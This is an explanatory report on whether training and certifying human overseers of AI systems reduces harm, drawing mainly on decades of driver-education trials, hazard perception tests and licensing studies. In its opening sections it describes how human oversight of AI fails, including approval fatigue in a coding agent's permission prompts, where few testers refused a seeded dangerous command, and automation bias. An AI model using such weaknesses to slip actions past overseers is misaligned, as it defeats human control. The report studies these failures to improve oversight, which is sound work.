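# Does training and certifying human overseers improve the oversight of AI systems?

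## What does it mean to train or certify someone who oversees an AI system?

An AI overseer is a person who watches an AI system's outputs or actions and is responsible for correcting, refusing or stopping them. Hospitals, welfare offices, software firms and robotaxi companies all rely on such people, and lawmakers and employers increasingly want them to be trained and sometimes certified. They expect qualified overseers to prevent more harm than unqualified ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines the effectiveness of human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so completing a course does not in itself make an overseer effective.

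### Three overseers at work

One kind of overseer is a doctor who checks a diagnostic system. In an example from Gaube and colleagues, an AI tool analyses CT scans of the head for fresh bleeding, highlights suspect regions and gives a probability score. A radiologist, who is both the tool's user and its overseer, reads the same scan, decides whether the tool is right and overrides it if not. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to a procedure the patient did not need.

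A programmer who works with an AI agent has a different job. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, long asked for the user's approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that sets in when people click through such prompts all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts. It also describes a controlled study in which 1,053 paid testers were each shown one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary prompt partway through a session. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic published the result while replacing most of these prompts with an automated check.

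Remote assistants for robotaxis answer questions that the cars cannot settle alone. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus without crashing. This preliminary account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

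The radiologist has a medical licence, the remote assistant has a driver's licence, and the programmer may have no credential. The licences certify skill in medicine and driving, but not in catching a machine's mistakes.

### Training, testing, credentials and authority

People who call for "qualified" overseers may have any of four things in mind, and they work by different routes.

Training changes a person through instruction and practice. For example, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes practice exercises that show people a system's errors so that they recognise such errors later when they oversee the real system.

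Testing, by contrast, selects among people who already differ in ability, so an employer can benefit from it without teaching anyone anything. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) lists colour-blindness and spatial-recognition assessments among the checks on its remote assistants. These can keep out applicants who would misread a traffic signal. How much a test helps depends on its predictive validity, the correlation between test scores and later performance on the job. If that correlation is near zero, the test picks overseers more or less at random, even if it is hard to pass.

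A credential is formal proof that a person may do a job. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently asked questions about data on certifications and licenses* separates two kinds by who issues them. A government agency grants a licence, which gives legal authority to work in an occupation. A non-governmental body grants a certification, which requires an examination but gives no such authority. The Bureau does not count certificates of attendance at short courses. People often use "certificate" more loosely, for any statement from an employer, school or professional body that someone completed training or passed a test, so it may represent a hard examination or an afternoon's attendance. Regardless of any effect on skill, credentials also shrink the pool of people who may do the job, so if the volume of AI outputs stays the same, each remaining overseer has less time for each output.

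Legal authority to work differs from authority on the job, which is the power to say no and have that decision stand. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes Polish job centres that used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisors had the formal right to override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisors also had heavy workloads and too little training, so the case does not isolate the effect of authority, but a certificate would not have helped an advisor whose manager had forbidden overrides. The EU's AI Act also treats training and authority as separate requirements. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises the Act as requiring organisations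 that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with competence, training and authority.

Sterz and colleagues argue that an overseer can reduce risk only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, meaning that they can take some action that would avert the harm, and epistemic access, meaning that they know enough about the situation to choose that action. They also need self-control, which a tired or bored person may lack, and fitting intentions, meaning that they want to do the job properly. Sterz and colleagues think training could in principle help with all four. This seems too generous for causal power, because a course can teach someone to use a stop button but can't add one to a system that lacks it.

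### From the course to the harm

For a credential to reduce harm, the course must leave overseers with knowledge, that knowledge must change how they work, the change must help them catch more errors, and catching those errors must prevent harm. Any of these steps can fail even when the earlier ones succeed.

People may forget what a course taught them, and a certificate of attendance cannot show whether they remember it. A course may also be accurate but leave out what the overseer needs to know, as when a radiologist learns how neural networks work but not which bleeds their AI tool tends to miss.

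Overseers may also fail to act on what they know. In Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments between 2016 and 2019, employees were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. According to EDPS, they had the theoretical power and the understanding to override the system. But management set targets for the volume of notices, and many went out without proper review, which more training seems unlikely to have prevented.

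Careful behaviour may not catch errors. Gaube and colleagues write that monitoring depends on the relevant information being available and on the overseer noticing it and interpreting it correctly. A conscientious person with a poor display can fail at the first step. Even good habits that a course would teach, such as reading the explanation for a recommendation, can lead to mistakes. EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some with the help of a machine-learning recommendation. The clinicians chose less accurately when the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

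Much of the trouble at this link is called automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system reports or fails to report. A person makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation, as when a radiologist signs off on a bleed that the tool marked but that is not there. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the radiologist overlooks a real bleed that the tool did not mark. Sterz and colleagues use the classic psychological definition, in which people treat the machine's answer "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". They add that the bias is most likely with systems that work well, because it is rational to pay attention to other things when the machine is nearly always right. A long run without bad consequences then makes people careless.

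The AI Act names automation bias and requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act's short definition simplifies decades of research, and that the duty of awareness does little about design and working context, which also cause the bias. Awareness is the knowledge link in the chain, and three links remain after it. They also note that the bias is hard to prove in a particular case, because nobody knows the correct answer for many decisions. Even where the answer is known, an overseer who accepts a wrong output might have made the same mistake without the system. Showing automation bias therefore requires comparing people who saw the output with people who did not.

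Finally, harm can happen even when an overseer catches an error. In 2020 Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A correction can also come too late. If a system wrongly picks someone out for arrest and a human reviewer then orders their release, the person has still spent time in custody.

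### Errors caught and good outputs stopped

Researchers can measure the link from behaviour to errors most directly, and they need two numbers to do it. The detection rate is the share of an AI system's errors that the overseer catches. The false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 2% are wrong, and the overseer has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The overseer would catch 12 of the 20 errors but also reject 49 of the 980 correct outputs.

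| | Overseer stops it | Overseer lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Correct output | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The overseer catches 12 errors, misses 8 and stops 49 good outputs. About four in five of the interventions are mistakes, even with a false alarm rate of only 5%, because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight. This overseer makes the right call on 943 of 1,000 outputs, while someone who approved everything without looking would be right on 980 and catch no errors.

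Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, analyse oversight in this way, as a problem of signal detection. The theory comes from the psychology of perception, and it separates two things that training might change. Sensitivity is how well a person tells wrong outputs from correct ones. The threshold is how much suspicion the person needs before stepping in. In the standard version of the theory, sensitivity is

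d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. For the invented overseer d′ is about 0.25 + 1.64, or 1.9. Now suppose a course makes this person more suspicious and no more discerning. Sensitivity stays at 1.9. If the false alarm rate rises to 12%, the detection rate rises to about 77%, and the overseer catches 15 errors instead of 12 while stopping 118 good outputs instead of 49. A study that measured only detection would score the course a success. It might be one, if the outputs are head scans and a false alarm costs a second look. For a programmer it means 69 more interruptions of harmless work.

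The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were seeded errors, which are known errors placed among real cases to measure whether the overseer catches them. Testers caught 13.6% of these commands, which is their detection rate. The post doesn't report their false alarm rate, or how often they refused safe commands, so readers cannot tell whether the testers were poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones or just reluctant to refuse anything.

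### Comparing trained and untrained people

Suppose a hospital finds that radiologists who took a course on AI errors catch more of those errors than colleagues who did not. The course may have helped, or the more careful radiologists may have signed up for it. A difference that existed before the training is called a selection effect. Selection effects are common among people with credentials, because people choose whether to seek a credential and examiners choose whom to pass.

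In Anthropic's figures, testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains a good part of the drop. But each tester met only one such command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the command's timing was random, the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start.

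A randomised trial deals with selection effects by assigning people to the course at random. With enough participants, the two groups will be alike on average in care, experience and motivation, and also in traits that nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between them comes from the course or from chance, and researchers can use statistics to estimate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. This works only if they compare everyone assigned to the course with everyone who was not, because excluding people who quit halfway reintroduces selection effects.

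Even a randomised trial can be hard to interpret if the course changes people's exposure, which is how much, and in what conditions, they do the risky activity. Someone who drives 20,000 miles a year, many of them at night, will tend to have more crashes than an equally good driver who only drives to the shops on Sundays. Similarly, a senior radiologist who receives all the difficult scans will tend to make more errors than an equally good colleague who receives easier ones. A course can increase exposure if its graduates start driving sooner or if a hospital gives them the harder cases. A trial that counts only total harm then can't separate any gain in skill from the added risk.

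Researchers also have to choose what to measure. Serious harm is rare, and most errors lead to none, as the school bus in Austin illustrates. Studies therefore often use a surrogate measure, which stands in for harm and is easier to collect, such as an examination score or drivers' own reports of how often they speed. A surrogate is useful to the extent that improving it also reduces harm, and somebody has to check whether it does. The detection rate is itself a surrogate, though it is much more directly connected to harm than a quiz score after a training video.

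Driver education lets researchers test the whole chain from training to credential to harm. Many people hold driving licences, and in many places new drivers take a course before they get one. The harm is measurable because police, hospitals and insurers record crashes. Researchers have run trials for decades, some of which followed people from the classroom to the crash records. Trust in the licence is strong all the same. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on robotaxi companies' remote assistants, treats a driver's licence as assurance of "a minimum standard of competence" without questioning it. AI oversight has no equivalent of the crash record, because the person best placed to report a missed error is the overseer who missed it.

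## Do driver education courses reduce crashes?

Early evidence that driver education reduced crashes was unreliable because teenagers who volunteered for a course were a lower-risk group to begin with (Williams, Preusser and Ledingham, 2009, *Feasibility Study on Evaluating Driver Education Curriculum*). From the 1940s, American researchers compared the crash records of teenagers who had taken a driving course with those of teenagers who had not. In 1964 a reviewer listed 30 such studies, most of them favourable. But when one team adjusted for intelligence and social class in 1966, the difference in collisions disappeared. An insurer could still sensibly offer course graduates a discount, as Allstate began to do in 1952, because they would make fewer claims even if the course had taught them nothing.

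### The DeKalb County trial

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ran a randomised trial in DeKalb County, Georgia, in the late 1970s and early 1980s to test whether driver education reduces crashes. The course's developers identified more than 1,700 things that drivers do, asked safety experts to rate how critical each was, and taught the important ones. The course lasted over 70 hours. *Review of the Literature on Driver Education Evaluation* (Lonero and Mayhew, 2010) breaks this down into 32 hours in the classroom, 16 in a simulator, 16 on a driving range, 3 on avoiding collisions and 3.3 on public roads, including 20 minutes at night. The project had four purpose-built training centres and instructors from around the country, and it cost more than $4 million.

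The researchers randomly assigned 16,338 high-school students to this course, a minimal course or no course, with about 5,400 in each group. All the students had said they wanted a licence as soon as possible. The minimal course covered roughly what the licence test required. Williams and colleagues say it took about 20 hours, with one hour on the road, but Lonero and Mayhew describe it as essentially the standard American course of 30 hours in class and 6 in the car.

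*School based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001), a Cochrane systematic review of trials, reported that 27.5% of students in the driver education group had at least one crash as a driver, against 26.7% of the control group. The relative risk, which is the first share divided by the second, was 1.03. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.98 to 1.09. Driver education may have made no difference, or it may have raised the number of students who crashed by several per cent. A reduction of more than about 2% is hard to reconcile with these figures.

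### Counting students or counting drivers

When only students who had obtained a licence were compared, those who had taken either course had fewer crashes in the first six months than those who had taken neither. The advantage then disappeared, but even a brief benefit would be worthwhile because the first months are the most dangerous.

Lund, Williams and Zador reanalysed the trial in 1986 and rejected this comparison. They counted every student assigned to a group, with or without a licence. Students assigned to the 70-hour course had a significantly greater hazard of crashing than the control students, and neither course reduced crashes even in the first six months. A hazard reflects how soon people crash as well as how many eventually do, which may be why this result was statistically significant and Roberts and Kwan's was not. Williams is also the first author of the 2009 feasibility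 study.

The two counts disagree because the courses changed who became a driver. Random assignment made the three groups of students alike, but the licence holders in each group still differed. A student who is lukewarm about driving might take the course, feel ready for the test, get a licence and drive a little. A similar student without the course might put off getting a licence. In a count of licence holders, the first student lowers the trained group's average crash rate, while the second is left out of the control group, so that group consists of keener drivers. Williams and colleagues report this pattern. Trained students got their licences sooner, and the licence holders in the control group drove more.

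Even in the raw totals, the result depends on whether crash rates are compared among all students or only among licence holders. Roberts and Kwan report that 87% of the educated students obtained a licence, against 84.3% of the controls. If only licence holders crashed, about 31.6% of them crashed in the educated group and 31.7% in the control group, so the small excess of crashes among educated students disappears.

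In *Effectiveness of Novice Driver Education*, a critique from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, Peck (1996) concludes that the DeKalb training increased teenage accidents by promoting earlier licensing. Peck also stresses that the right unit of analysis depends on the policy decision. A school board deciding whether to offer a course should want to know what happens to all its students, since earlier licensing is one of the consequences. A parent whose child will start driving on a fixed date would rather know the effect on a given driver, but the DeKalb trial can't provide an unbiased estimate of that effect.

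Legislators let course graduates drive early because they believe that the course makes them safer, but the trial did not find that effect. Some defenders of driver education still think it unfair to blame a course for crashes that follow from earlier licensing, because society has decided that 16-year-olds may drive and any group of drivers will have crashes. Mobility is a benefit, and a study that counts only crashes leaves it out, but these defenders are assuming the safety effect that legislators relied on when they allowed early licensing.

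The DeKalb trial could have missed a real benefit because control students were free to take lessons elsewhere. They also had a reason to prepare, since passing a special road test earned them an insurance discount. The trial therefore compared a school course with whatever instruction families arranged themselves, and nobody tracked how much that was. This weakness doesn't explain why the 70-hour course did no better than the minimal one. In a six-year follow-up described by Lonero and Mayhew, the minimal group had 6% fewer crashes than the controls, and nobody has a good explanation for that.

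### Later trials and courses for licensed drivers

Roberts and Kwan found only two other trials that compared school-based driver education with none.

| Trial | Students | Crashed, with education | Crashed, without | Relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeKalb County, US | 16,338 | 27.5% | 26.7% | 1.03 (0.98 to 1.09) |
| New Zealand | 788 | 16% | 14.5% | 1.10 (0.76 to 1.59) |
| Australia | about 800 | 42% | 42% | 1.01 (0.83 to 1.23) |

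The two small trials provide little evidence about crashes on their own. The New Zealand interval runs from a 24% reduction to a 59% increase. Williams and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of new drivers crash in their first year, a trial needs about 6,200 people in each group to detect a 10% reduction reliably, and 25,000 in each group to detect a 5% reduction. The New Zealand trial does provide strong evidence that people offered the course got their licences sooner. Young men who were offered it took 111 days on average, compared with 300 for those who were not, and young women took 105 days, compared with 415.

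A few trials with other designs look more favourable to driver education. In California in 1979, students who practised partly on an off-road range had 33% fewer crashes in their first year than students who practised only on the road. Lonero and Mayhew object that systematic reviews have passed over this trial. But both groups took a course, so the trial can't show whether teaching beats no teaching, and nobody measured how much either group drove. In Sweden, 17-year-olds who received professional lessons on top of parental teaching crashed more in the first year and less in the second, with no difference overall. Lonero and Mayhew also describe a Norwegian meta-analysis of 16 studies. Across all the studies, people with driver education had 1.9% fewer crashes per driver. In the randomised trials alone, there was no difference per driver, and people with driver education had 11% more crashes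 per kilometre.

Courses for people who already have a licence can't speed up licensing, so they offer a cleaner test of the teaching itself. *Post-licence driver education for the prevention of road traffic crashes* (Ker, Roberts and colleagues, 2008), another Cochrane review, found 24 trials with more than 300,000 participants. AstraZeneca's head of occupational safety commissioned the review to find out whether the driver education the company was buying for its sales staff worked. Across the 15 trials that reported crashes, the relative risk of a crash was 0.98 (interval 0.96 to 1.01). Traffic offences fell by 4%, though Ker and colleagues suspect that biases in the trials may explain this.

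The pooled programs ranged from a mailed advisory letter to courses with several sessions, and 20 of the 24 trials dealt with drivers who had bad records. Averaging such different programs could hide the effect of a good course. Yet neither group sessions nor individual instruction did substantially better than correspondence, and the trials were of poor quality, which in this field tends to make courses look more effective than they are. *A review of the literature evaluating the Defensive Driving Course* (Lund and Williams, 1985) had already reported that tendency in 14 controlled studies of one popular American course. Large benefits appeared only in the flawed studies, while the strong ones showed fewer violations and no consistent effect on crashes.

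Akbari, Lankarani and colleagues (2021), in *Is driver education contributing towards road safety?*, reviewed seven systematic reviews covering learners, young drivers and older people. Education improved knowledge and driving performance and slightly reduced offences, but Akbari and colleagues conclude that it did not reduce crashes or injuries. Their overview includes both Cochrane reviews, so it is not fully independent of them. It also describes one review of drivers over 55 inconsistently, first as showing fewer crashes and later as showing little or no effect on them. The gap between performance and crashes is consistent with DeKalb, where graduates of the long course did better than the other students on a road test.

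### Driver2020

Most of the trials above are decades old, and courses have changed. The British Department for Transport's *Driver 2020 evaluation*, published in November 2025, tested newer ideas. The Transport Research Laboratory recruited 28,521 people aged 17 to 24 and randomly offered them one of five interventions or nothing.

*Driver2020* (Helman and Weekley, 2024) reports a trial of five interventions for learners and newly qualified drivers. Learners could get an app for logging practice, online training in hazard perception (spotting dangers early), or a class on safe driving, which moved online during the COVID-19 pandemic. People who had just passed their test could get a telematics app, which scored their driving and rewarded good scores with treats such as coffee vouchers, or a mentoring agreement, in which they and a parent or other mentor set limits on risky driving such as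 trips at night. The trial used a randomised encouragement design, in which participants were randomly selected to be offered an intervention and could choose whether to take it up. Researchers surveyed participants about collisions over their first year of driving.

| Intervention | Offered to | Used it | Collisions per 1,000 miles | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logbook app | Learners | 3% | 0.045 | 0.045 |
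| Hazard perception training | Learners | 11% | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Safe-driving class | Learners | 5% | 0.042 | 0.045 |
| Mentoring agreement | New drivers | 4% | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Telematics app | New drivers | 16% | 0.041 | 0.039 |

None of the five interventions reduced self-reported collisions by a statistically detectable amount. Hardly anyone used them, even though the researchers counted a person as a user after one recorded journey or one online module.

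Too few people used the interventions for the trial to show whether they work for people who complete them. Suppose that the hazard perception training cut its users' collisions by a fifth, which would be a large effect, and that 11% of the group used it. The whole group would have about 2% fewer collisions. Williams and colleagues calculated that detecting even a 5% difference takes 25,000 people in each group, and the groups that Helman and Weekley analysed had between about 700 and 2,400. The trial also doesn't show what would happen if a government made the training compulsory. It does support the narrower conclusion that a voluntary scheme offering young drivers these interventions, with small incentives, is unlikely to make a noticeable difference to collisions.

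Helman and Weekley therefore also compared users with similar members of the control group on surrogate measures. People who used the hazard perception training reported less speeding in their first three months, averaging 11.4 against 14.3 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always). Mentoring users did 26% of their driving in the dark after four to six months, against 30%. Telematics users, however, described their own driving as slightly more careless and risky than the control group described theirs, perhaps because the app had made them more honest about it. Most of these differences are very small, and they rest on self-report. They may also reflect selection effects, because people chose whether to use the interventions.

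The pandemic also closed test centres, so fewer than half the intended number of learners completed the trial. About two-thirds of the participants were women. These problems affected the intervention and control groups alike, so they limit how far the result generalises more than they bias it.

Comparing drivers who took a course with those who declined it can be misleading. In *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, Farmer and Wells (2015) randomly offered a free 90-minute course to about half of 2,976 teenagers who had finished basic driver education at a school in Maryland. Only 16% of those offered the course took it. They had 6.7 police-recorded crashes per 100,000 days, 26% fewer than the 9.1 among those who declined. But the rate for everyone offered the course was 8.7, almost the same as the 8.6 among teenagers who received no offer. Those who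 took the course also had no citations for alcohol, while those who declined had 22. Skid training is unlikely to have affected alcohol use, so the two groups probably differed from the start. There were only 12 crashes among those who took the course, and Farmer and Wells say they cannot rule out a benefit from completing it.

### The favourable evidence

The best recent evidence for driver education is *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers* (Walshe, Romer and colleagues, 2022), which used licence and crash records to follow 136,643 people under 25 who first took Ohio's road test in 2018. Ohio requires applicants under 18 to hold a learner's permit for six months, take 24 hours of classes and 8 hours of professional driving lessons, and practise for another 50 hours. Applicants aged 18 or over can skip all of this, and nearly all do.

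Although they were the youngest, the 16-year-olds had 129.7 crashes per 1,000 licensed drivers in their first year, against 179.9 for people who got their licence at 18. After adjustment for neighbourhood income and education, time on a permit and test performance, the 16-year-olds' rate was still 19% lower, and 27% lower in the first two months. They also failed their first road test less often (21.6% against 37.5%). Walshe and colleagues suggest that policymakers take another look at mandatory training, and cite a 2011 analysis of DeKalb that also found 13.1% fewer crashes in the first six months.

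The Ohio study can't isolate the effect of training, though. Younger drivers also faced limits on when and how they could drive, and the researchers had no data on mileage. Only 0.8% of applicants aged 18 or over had completed training, too few to compare with untrained people of the same age. The crash rates at other ages also don't fit well with the theory that training made the difference. Seventeen-year-olds, who face the same training rules as 16-year-olds, had 158.3 crashes per 1,000 drivers, while people who got their licence between 21 and 24, mostly without training, had 130.5. Some of the 18-year-olds had probably waited because they could not afford the $400 to $550 for the course and fees, and poorer neighbourhoods had higher crash rates at every stage of the analysis. Walshe and colleagues could adjust only for differences between neighbourhoods, not between families.

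Nebraska avoids one of these problems because it gives teenagers the same provisional licence whether they take driver education or submit a log of 50 hours of supervised practice. In *Driver education and teen crashes and traffic violations*, Shell, Newman and colleagues (2015) compared the two routes among 151,880 teenagers. In the first year, 11.1% of the driver education group crashed and 10.4% received a traffic violation, compared with 12.9% and 18.3% of the log group. The driver education group still did better after adjustment for sex, ethnicity, household income, urban or rural home and age. But teenagers chose their route, and Shell told the University of Nebraska–Lincoln (2016) that girls, white teenagers, city-dwellers and those from better-off families were more likely to choose the course. The two groups probably also differed in unmeasured ways, such as how strict the parents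 were. The log is also weak evidence of practice, since a parent can sign for hours that the teenager never drove.

Denmark overhauled its driver education in 1986, adding defensive driving, night practice and progressively harder lessons. Crashes among the affected drivers fell by 35%, compared with 17% among drivers aged 25 to 54, whom the change did not affect. The new course was compulsory, which removes the selection problem, but the comparison assumes that young and older drivers would have followed the same trend without the reform. The result still suggests that a demanding compulsory course might reduce crashes even though short or voluntary ones have not.

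### Why courses might fail

The best-documented reason is that the courses lead teenagers to get licences earlier. When some Connecticut high schools dropped driver education, licensing among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by 73% and crashes fell substantially. Fewer licences also meant fewer crashes in Louisiana, which in 1993 required 15-year-olds to take a 26-hour course that cost several hundred dollars. A third fewer of them had licences, and crashes per 15-year-old fell by 11% to 20%, although crashes per licensed 15-year-old rose. Some places have also let course graduates leave the restricted stages of graduated licensing early, and Farmer and Wells cite evidence that this increases crashes. A credential earned through training can do harm if it gives people access to risk sooner and the training doesn't make up for it.

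Earlier licensing can't be the whole explanation, because courses for licensed drivers have also failed to reduce crashes. These courses may make people overconfident. Williams and colleagues cite studies from Norway, Finland and elsewhere in which young people, especially men, who had learned advanced manoeuvres such as skid control crashed more than comparable drivers who had not. This may be because skid training can raise drivers' confidence without raising their skill, as a 1996 Swedish experiment found, and drivers who feel able to handle ice have less reason to slow down for it.

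The evidence on skid training is mixed, though it is usually summarized as showing that the training backfires. Lonero and Mayhew list the same Norwegian and Finnish research among the positive findings, for night-driving training in Norway and for slippery-road training among older novices in Finland. Both readings could be correct if the same training helps a cautious 30-year-old but emboldens a 19-year-old. Newer courses like the one in Maryland try to prevent overconfidence by letting students lose control at low speed, so that they learn their limits and avoid skids. The Maryland trial showed no increase in crashes, but it was too small to rule one out.

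Courses are also short, and they spend most of their time on handling the car. The DeKalb course was long by normal standards but included little more than three hours on the road, while the new drivers in Driver2020 had practised for more than 70 hours before their test. Safety may also not be why students attend. Helman and Weekley report that the learners they interviewed mainly wanted to pass the test and were drawn to material that would help them pass. Adding hours alone would probably not make courses more effective, since DeKalb's minimal course did as well as its long one.

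Many researchers think crashes come more from drivers' choices than from lack of skill. A course can teach someone how to keep a safe distance, but the driver decides whether to do it when friends are in the car. *Driver's Education* (Sparks, 2018) reports a study that used cameras and motion trackers to follow the same teenagers before and after they got their licences. They were eight times more likely to crash or have a close call in their first three months with a licence than in their last three months on a learner's permit. Their skills are very unlikely to have dropped that suddenly, but they no longer had to drive with an adult beside them, although that adult had helped watch for hazards as well as discouraging bad behaviour.

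Lonero and Mayhew describe a 2003 study which found that young drivers' non-fatal crashes mostly involved simple mistakes, such as failing to look before turning left or to watch the car ahead, and seldom involved extreme risk-taking. Crash risk also falls steeply within the first few months of driving, too fast for growing maturity to be the main cause. Inexperience therefore seems to matter a great deal, but it seems to affect how well drivers notice and anticipate danger more than how well they steer or brake. *Literature on driver training, motor sport, and crashes on public roads*, a review from the Queensland University of Technology, finds limited evidence that courses teaching these cognitive skills do better than purely technical ones, and notes that many of the evaluations lacked a proper control group.

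## Have driving tests, licence limits and safer vehicles done better than courses?

Limits on new drivers and changes to cars have reduced crashes more clearly than courses have. The evidence on tests is less consistent. A test of how early drivers notice danger seems to help, but nobody has a good estimate of the ordinary road test's effect. Screening older drivers may have shifted some of the harm from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists.

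### Hazard perception tests

A hazard perception test measures how early a driver notices that a situation is becoming dangerous. The candidate watches a film shot from the driver's seat and clicks when a hazard starts to develop. *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010) describes a clip in which a cyclist comes round a bend towards the camera, just beyond a parked car. Another car then appears behind the cyclist, and it will have to pull out to overtake at about the time the camera car reaches the parked one. An experienced driver may respond as soon as the cyclist comes into view. Someone who waits until the two moving cars are about to meet has poor hazard perception, however fast their reactions.

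Frank McKenna and Jeff Crick developed an early version of the hazard perception test around 1991. According to the University of Reading's *Improving road safety by developing a hazard perception test for drivers*, expert police drivers responded to hazards sooner than other experienced drivers, who responded sooner than new drivers. A later training programme cut response times by about half a second, in which a car at 30 miles per hour travels nearly seven metres. TRL's *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* lists four reasons hazard perception suited a licensing test: examiners can measure it reliably, it improves with driving experience, instructors can teach it, and people who are better at it crash less.

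Britain added the hazard test to its licensing process in November 2002, during *Cohort II*, the Department for Transport's six-year study of learners and new drivers. The study started with 42,851 learners and surveyed those who passed about their accidents, so Wells and colleagues (2008) could compare new drivers who had taken the hazard test with those who had qualified without it. They estimated that the test reduced accidents in the first year of driving by 11.3%, and accidents for which the driver accepted some blame by 17.4%. Both figures exclude low-speed accidents and accidents off the public road. Both are also imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals that extend down to reductions of 0.3% and 3% respectively.

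Helman and colleagues call the test "a major success story", which seems a little strong. Nobody assigned learners to the test at random, and people who qualified before and after 2002 may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. The accidents were self-reported, and drivers who have practised spotting hazards may judge blame differently. The number of respondents also fell from over 10,000 at six months to under 2,000 at three years.

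Another result from the study is hard to reconcile with the estimated 11.3% reduction in accidents. Among new drivers who had taken the test, those with the highest scores had 9.4% fewer accidents than those with the lowest. If the test reduces accidents by improving hazard perception, its average benefit should be smaller than this gap, but the estimated benefit is slightly larger. This could be chance, since both figures are imprecise. A single test score is also a noisy measure of skill, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Or something else may have made new drivers safer at about the same time.

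Evidence from Australia links individual scores to later crashes. Queensland introduced its own video test in 2008, and Horswill, Hill and Wetton, in *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?*, followed drivers for a year after they took it. Those who failed were 25% more likely to crash while driving forward in traffic (interval 6% to 48%), after adjustment for age, sex and how much they drove. The last adjustment is valuable because most studies of new drivers lack it. However, the three researchers also designed the test, according to the University of Queensland's *Perception at the wheel*. They chose the pass mark for the analysis with a statistical method that looks for the score best separating two groups. If they applied it to the same drivers whose crashes they counted, the link will look somewhat stronger than it would in a different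 group of drivers.

A 25% difference in crash rates between people who pass a test and people who fail it is useful for understanding crashes but is a poor basis for deciding who should drive. If 8% of the people who pass crash within a year, then 10% of those who fail will crash. Refusing licences to 1,000 people who fail would prevent about 100 crashes, but it would also keep 900 people off the road who would not have crashed. Only 20 of the 100 crashes reflect the extra risk among people who fail, since 80 of every 1,000 people who pass would also crash.

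People who fail can practise and try again, so the test probably helps mainly by making learners prepare. Helman and colleagues assume that it does so, through video packages and lessons that teach hazard perception. They suggest this preparation might work when ordinary courses do not because people rarely transfer a skill to a very different setting, and a lesson beside an instructor is unlike driving at night with only friends in the car. Film of real hazards at least resembles what a driver has to notice. In the Cohort II data, learners who had practised more in busy town centres drove longer before their first collision, which fits this explanation but could also reflect where they lived.

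A compulsory test also reaches people who would not take a voluntary course. *A review of interventions* (Pressley, Fernández-Medina and colleagues, 2016), which covers measures for young and novice drivers, recommended a proper trial of hazard perception training. When Driver2020 offered such training to learners, only 11% used it. By contrast, British candidates took about 1.3 million hazard perception tests in 2012, and every candidate had a reason to practise.

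### Road tests and the waivers of 2020

Performance on the ordinary road test predicts crashes. Walshe and colleagues found that in Ohio, each failed attempt before passing was associated with 8% more crashes in the first year with a licence and 11% more in the first two months. About 30% of applicants failed the first time, but 95% eventually got a licence, so the test delays weak drivers more than it excludes them. Its value therefore depends on how much they improve between attempts.

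Several American states suspended the driving test in 2020 because of the pandemic, which made it possible to see what happens without one. From May 2020, Wisconsin let 16- and 17-year-olds skip the test if they had completed driver education and supervised practice and a parent signed a waiver. The head of the state's Division of Motor Vehicles told WPR, the state's public radio network, that 3.2% of the teenagers who used the waiver had crashed, compared with 3.9% of those who took the test. The Wisconsin Department of Transportation (2023) reported "no negative effect on driver safety" after 144,082 waivers. It ended the programme in December 2023 because only the legislature could make it permanent.

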